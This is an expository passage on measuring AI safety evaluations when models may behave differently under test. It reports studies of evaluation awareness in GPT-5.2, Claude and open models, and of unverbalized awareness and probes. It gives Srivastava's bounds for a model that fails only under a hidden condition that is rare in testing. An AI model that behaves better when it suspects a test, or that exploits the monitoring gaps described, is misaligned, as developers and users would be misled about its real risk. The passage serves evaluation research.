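A developer could measure the audit's sensitivity by planting invented kinds of misbehaviour in the sample, with ten cases of each, and counting how many kinds the audit finds. By the rule of three, the audit would have to find about 30 planted kinds without a miss to show that it overlooks fewer than 10%. It would have to find about 600 to show that it overlooks fewer than 0.5%, which is the allowance for each behaviour in the threshold calculation.

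## Models that behave differently when tested

The methods for estimating rates of rare behaviour assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. If it doesn't, the test measures the wrong rate, and a larger test of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Write $p_T$ for the failure rate in tests and $p_D$ for the rate in deployment. If a tester uses the score on $n$ test prompts as a forecast of $p_D$, the expected squared error is

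$$(p_T-p_D)^2+\frac{p_T(1-p_T)}{n}$$

Suppose a model fails on 20 of every 100,000 test prompts and 60 of every 100,000 prompts in use. With 100,000 test prompts, the standard error is about 4.5 per 100,000. With 10 million, it falls to 0.45, but the forecast is still 40 per 100,000 too low. A better grader can't help either, because the existing one may already label every test reply correctly.

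A gap like this can have three causes, which call for different remedies.

A model may react to signs that it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether the model states this or testers can detect it in another way. If that recognition changes the model's behaviour, testers need tests that look like real use.

The model's behaviour may also depend on a condition that is rare in tests and common in use, even if the model has no representation of testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Testing in snow would fix this, but the tester first has to know that snow matters.

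A model may behave differently when tested simply because it is sensitive to format. For example, it may answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions differently no matter who asks. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that exam-like wording made the open model GPT-OSS-20B reason longer about maths problems but did not consistently make it more accurate. The paper treats this as evaluation awareness, but the wording may just have prompted the model to be thorough. A tester can separate the two explanations by keeping the request and its format fixed and changing only the evidence about who is asking.

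### Three measurements on GPT-5.2

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025. Needham's team found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use much better than chance.

Williams and colleagues repeated this task with GPT-5.2 and added two measures based on the model's reasoning. They compared production conversations with traditional tests of scheming, reward hacking, coding and question answering.

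| Measure | What it records | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole transcript and labels it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness | The model's reasoning explicitly mentions that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | The model reasons about how others oversee or score it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

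In same-model replays, GPT-5.2's rates on all three measures were within 2.6× of production.

Detection measures whether a model can recognise a test when a copy of it is asked to label the transcript. The model may never consider whether it is being tested while taking the test. During the capability tests, for example, GPT-5.2 never stated that it was in an alignment test, although the detector classified nearly all of them as tests. The detector relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of its apparent mistakes on production transcripts involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

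Stated awareness and metagaming show what the model considered while it worked, but only if it wrote this down. Williams and colleagues also used monitors to judge whether such thoughts influenced the model's decisions, and found that they did so more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

The detection rates give a rough idea of how far tests could underestimate misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only in conversations that the detector would not label as tests, and equally often in all of them. At most 1.1% of traditional test transcripts go unlabelled, compared with 94.6% of production conversations, so traditional tests would underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of at least 86. If the detector labelled replays as tests 2.6 times as often as production conversations, or 14% of the time, the replays would underestimate the rate by a factor of only 1.1.

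That calculation assumes the model can't recognise a replay by any cue the detector misses. The comparison was also easier than a real forecast, where GPT-5.2 would have had to continue an older model's conversations and might have noticed the difference.

### Awareness that a model does not state

The two measures based on reasoning miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Detection can't identify these cases either, because it doesn't show whether the model recognised the test at the time.

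Stated awareness can be misleading because a newer model can recognise tests more often than its predecessor but mention them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 11.0% of cases and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3%. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

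In OpenAI's production data, statements of evaluation awareness fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. The replay's forecast of 2.7 was a good prediction of what the model would write, but it also provides no evidence about whether the model recognised fewer tests or only mentioned fewer of them.

It is uncertain how much models recognise tests without saying so. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used models trained to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to their code when they believed they were in a test. By default, these models stated nearly all of their awareness in their reasoning. When told to answer immediately, without reasoning, they left a significant amount unstated. Another forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos has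 behaved as though it recognised a test without any trace of this in its reasoning.

Researchers want to detect a model's unstated awareness of being tested from its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Heidari and colleagues built a *linear probe*, which scores activations along a single direction. They derived the direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a user or an evaluator. In all six open models they studied, the probe separated prompts in an honesty benchmark from real WildChat messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark stated no awareness of being tested.

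The benchmark and WildChat prompts differed in topic, style and length, and the probe may have picked up some of those differences, so this result doesn't show that the models recognised the tests without saying so. For individual prompts, the probe's scores were almost unrelated to stated awareness, with correlations below 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well.

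Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a known answer for checking such methods. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid discussing tests in its reasoning. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of replies, while the reasoning mentioned a test question only 17% of the time. The team tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of method for reading activations, but none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

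However, a missing symbol doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a test, especially when it was acting as an agent. When the system prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation, the symbol appeared in 94.3% of replies to HarmBench's harmful requests but in only 0.4% of replies in the agentic misalignment test.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness makes a forecast wrong only if the model would have behaved differently without it. The direction of the change in behaviour may depend on what the model thinks the test is for.

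*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a single rate of evaluation awareness can hide which kind of test a model suspects. A model may write that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions or testing its limits. In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-32B complied with requests from FORTRESS, a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it mentioned a test of ability than when it mentioned a test of its limits. Some of this gap may come from the requests themselves, since an obviously dangerous request could make the model both suspect a safety test and refuse.

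A more direct experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. This made almost all the models mention testing more often and greatly reduced their bias. But most tests contain much weaker cues than this. Without the added sentence, replies that mentioned a test were only somewhat less biased than those that didn't.

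Researchers can also intervene inside the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes one such experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Awareness of being tested may have been restraining the model, but the same result would occur if those features helped it refuse for other reasons.

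Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found evidence for this second explanation in another model. They identified neurons that behaved differently when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held 5,000 of them at the values they usually had on other text. Across the models and benchmarks in their main experiments, the share of replies that stated awareness of being tested was between 12.6% and 51.8% before this change and at most 1.4% after it.

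In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even among replies that didn't mention a test. The loss of written statements about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. About half of the fall disappeared when the team preserved the part of the neurons' output associated with refusal. The intervention had therefore weakened refusal directly, so attributing the whole fall to awareness would overestimate awareness's effect. The rest of the fall could come from unstated awareness or from other functions of the same neurons.

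Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models. This changed the models' answers little, if at all. The result fits the 4% to 10% figure, but both concern written statements, and a model might still act on awareness it hasn't written down.

None of these experiments compared tests with production. Same-model replay makes that comparison without having to measure awareness. For the nine kinds of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.2, the replayed and production rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.2, so any awareness during the replay probably had little effect on the replayed rates. Nobody can make the same comparison for severe behaviour that is too rare to count.

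Testers can reduce the problem by designing better scenarios. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested in agentic misalignment tests depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the surrounding details were realistic. A scenario with convincing emails can still look like a test if nobody would give an AI agent the task.

### A condition that tests almost never meet

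Srivastava asks how wrong a forecast can be when a model's behaviour depends on a condition that the tester can't observe. The main result has four premises:

1. The model's behaviour depends on a hidden condition that each prompt either meets or doesn't meet.
2. At most a share $\varepsilon$ of test prompts meet the condition, and at least a larger share $\delta$ of prompts in use do.
3. When a prompt doesn't meet the condition, the model replies exactly as a safe model would. When a prompt does, a single reply is enough to tell the two models apart.
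4. The tester draws $m$ prompts independently from the test distribution, sees only the model's replies, and has no prompts from real use.

Suppose the average harm per reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by $L$ when a prompt meets the condition. The unsafe model's risk in deployment is then at least $\delta L$ higher than the safe model's.

All $m$ test prompts miss the condition with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. When they do, the results are equally consistent with both models. A forecast that is right for the safe model is too low for the unsafe one, and a forecast halfway between them is wrong for both. Srivastava shows that for at least one of the two models, the average error of any forecasting method is at least

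$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

(This is conservative. A sharper version of the same argument gives a bound twice as large.)

The bound depends on the expected number of exposures, $m\varepsilon$, because $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is approximately $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. Suppose 1 in 100,000 test prompts meets the condition, and 1 in 10 prompts in deployment does. The unsafe model fails on every prompt that meets the condition and on no others, while the safe model never fails. The unsafe model then fails on 1 in 10 prompts in deployment.

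| Test prompts | Expected exposures | Chance of missing the condition | Lower bound on average error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2,260 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 920 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 0.05 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |

A model could fail every time a certain condition is met, and only then. If that condition occurs in one in ten user requests but only one in 100,000 test prompts, a tester who runs 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing a perfect score. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once.

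The last row looks reassuring only because the tester in this proof is choosing between two possible models and knows the deployed failure rate of each, so a single failure is enough to identify the right one. A real tester who saw 10 failures in a million prompts would probably forecast 1 failure per 100,000, which is 10,000 times too low. Srivastava remarks that the average of the test results becomes accurate once there are enough exposures, but the rate it approaches is the failure rate in tests. To estimate the deployed rate from it, the tester also needs to know how often prompts in deployment meet the condition.

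Srivastava also considers testers who choose each prompt based on earlier replies. If the condition is scattered at random over all possible prompts, no strategy improves the chance of hitting it. The lower bound is then $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or only about 0.2 per 100,000 in the example with 10,000 prompts. The bound is so small because such a condition is just as rare in use as in tests. To make the condition common in use but still impossible to find, Srivastava has to assume that the deployment environment holds a cryptographic secret and uses it to build prompts that meet the condition.

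### How plausible the worst case is

Srivastava states that the proofs use worst-case models and don't imply that models trained in the usual way behave this way. In the cryptographic case, someone has to build the mechanism deliberately.

A mismatch between tests and use is much more ordinary. Long conversations, browser tools and particular languages can be common in use but rare in a benchmark. A model that misbehaved only when it detected no signs of a test would be another example of this mismatch, since the detector left at most 1.1% of GPT-5.2's traditional test transcripts unlabelled.

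The third premise is harder to satisfy. A car that drives badly in snow will probably also struggle in sleet or heavy rain, which gives the tester a warning. Similarly, a model that misuses tools in long conversations may do so occasionally in short ones. The theorem excludes such warnings by assuming that the unsafe model is otherwise identical to a safe one. This is a strong assumption for ordinary training, and Srivastava does not measure how often real models come close to meeting it.

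The fourth premise fails when a developer replays real conversations. If one in ten recent conversations meets the condition, 10,000 random replays will include about 1,000 that meet it, and the lower bound becomes negligible. Replays can still miss a condition that arises only after release.

### Access to internals and monitoring after release

Srivastava argues that access to a model's internals can get around these limits. A probe could detect from the activations whether a prompt meets the condition. If the probe's sensitivity and specificity are known, the tester can correct its count in the same way that the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects a grader's. To estimate the deployed risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of a larger error, Srivastava calculates that it is enough to have

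$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and the same number from tests, where $\gamma$ is the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. With a $\gamma$ of 0.8, a tolerance of 1 percentage point and an $\eta$ of 5%, this comes to about 1.5 million samples of each kind. For a tolerance of 10 per 100,000, it is 10,000 times as many.

Even these numbers may be too low, because the proof treats the whole test sample as if it measured how harmful the model is when prompts meet the condition. If only 1 in 100,000 test prompts meets the condition, a test with 1.5 million prompts would produce about 15 relevant replies.

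The method also requires a probe for the right condition, so somebody must already suspect what the condition is. Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that current probes can't reliably detect evaluation awareness. The developer also needs samples from deployment, which don't exist before release. Srivastava allows earlier data as a substitute, but this adds an error of up to $\tau L$, where $\tau$ measures how far the substitute's distribution is from real use. If $\tau$ is only 0.01 and $L$ is 1, the added error could be as large as 1,000 per 100,000.

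Srivastava therefore recommends combining tests with other safeguards, including monitoring after release. In the worked example, one in ten real prompts meets the condition, so the first 100 conversations after release would almost certainly include a failure for monitoring to catch, whereas 10,000 test prompts would probably include none. A developer could limit the harm by releasing the model to a small group first, if that group's requests resemble everyone else's and the monitor can detect the failure.
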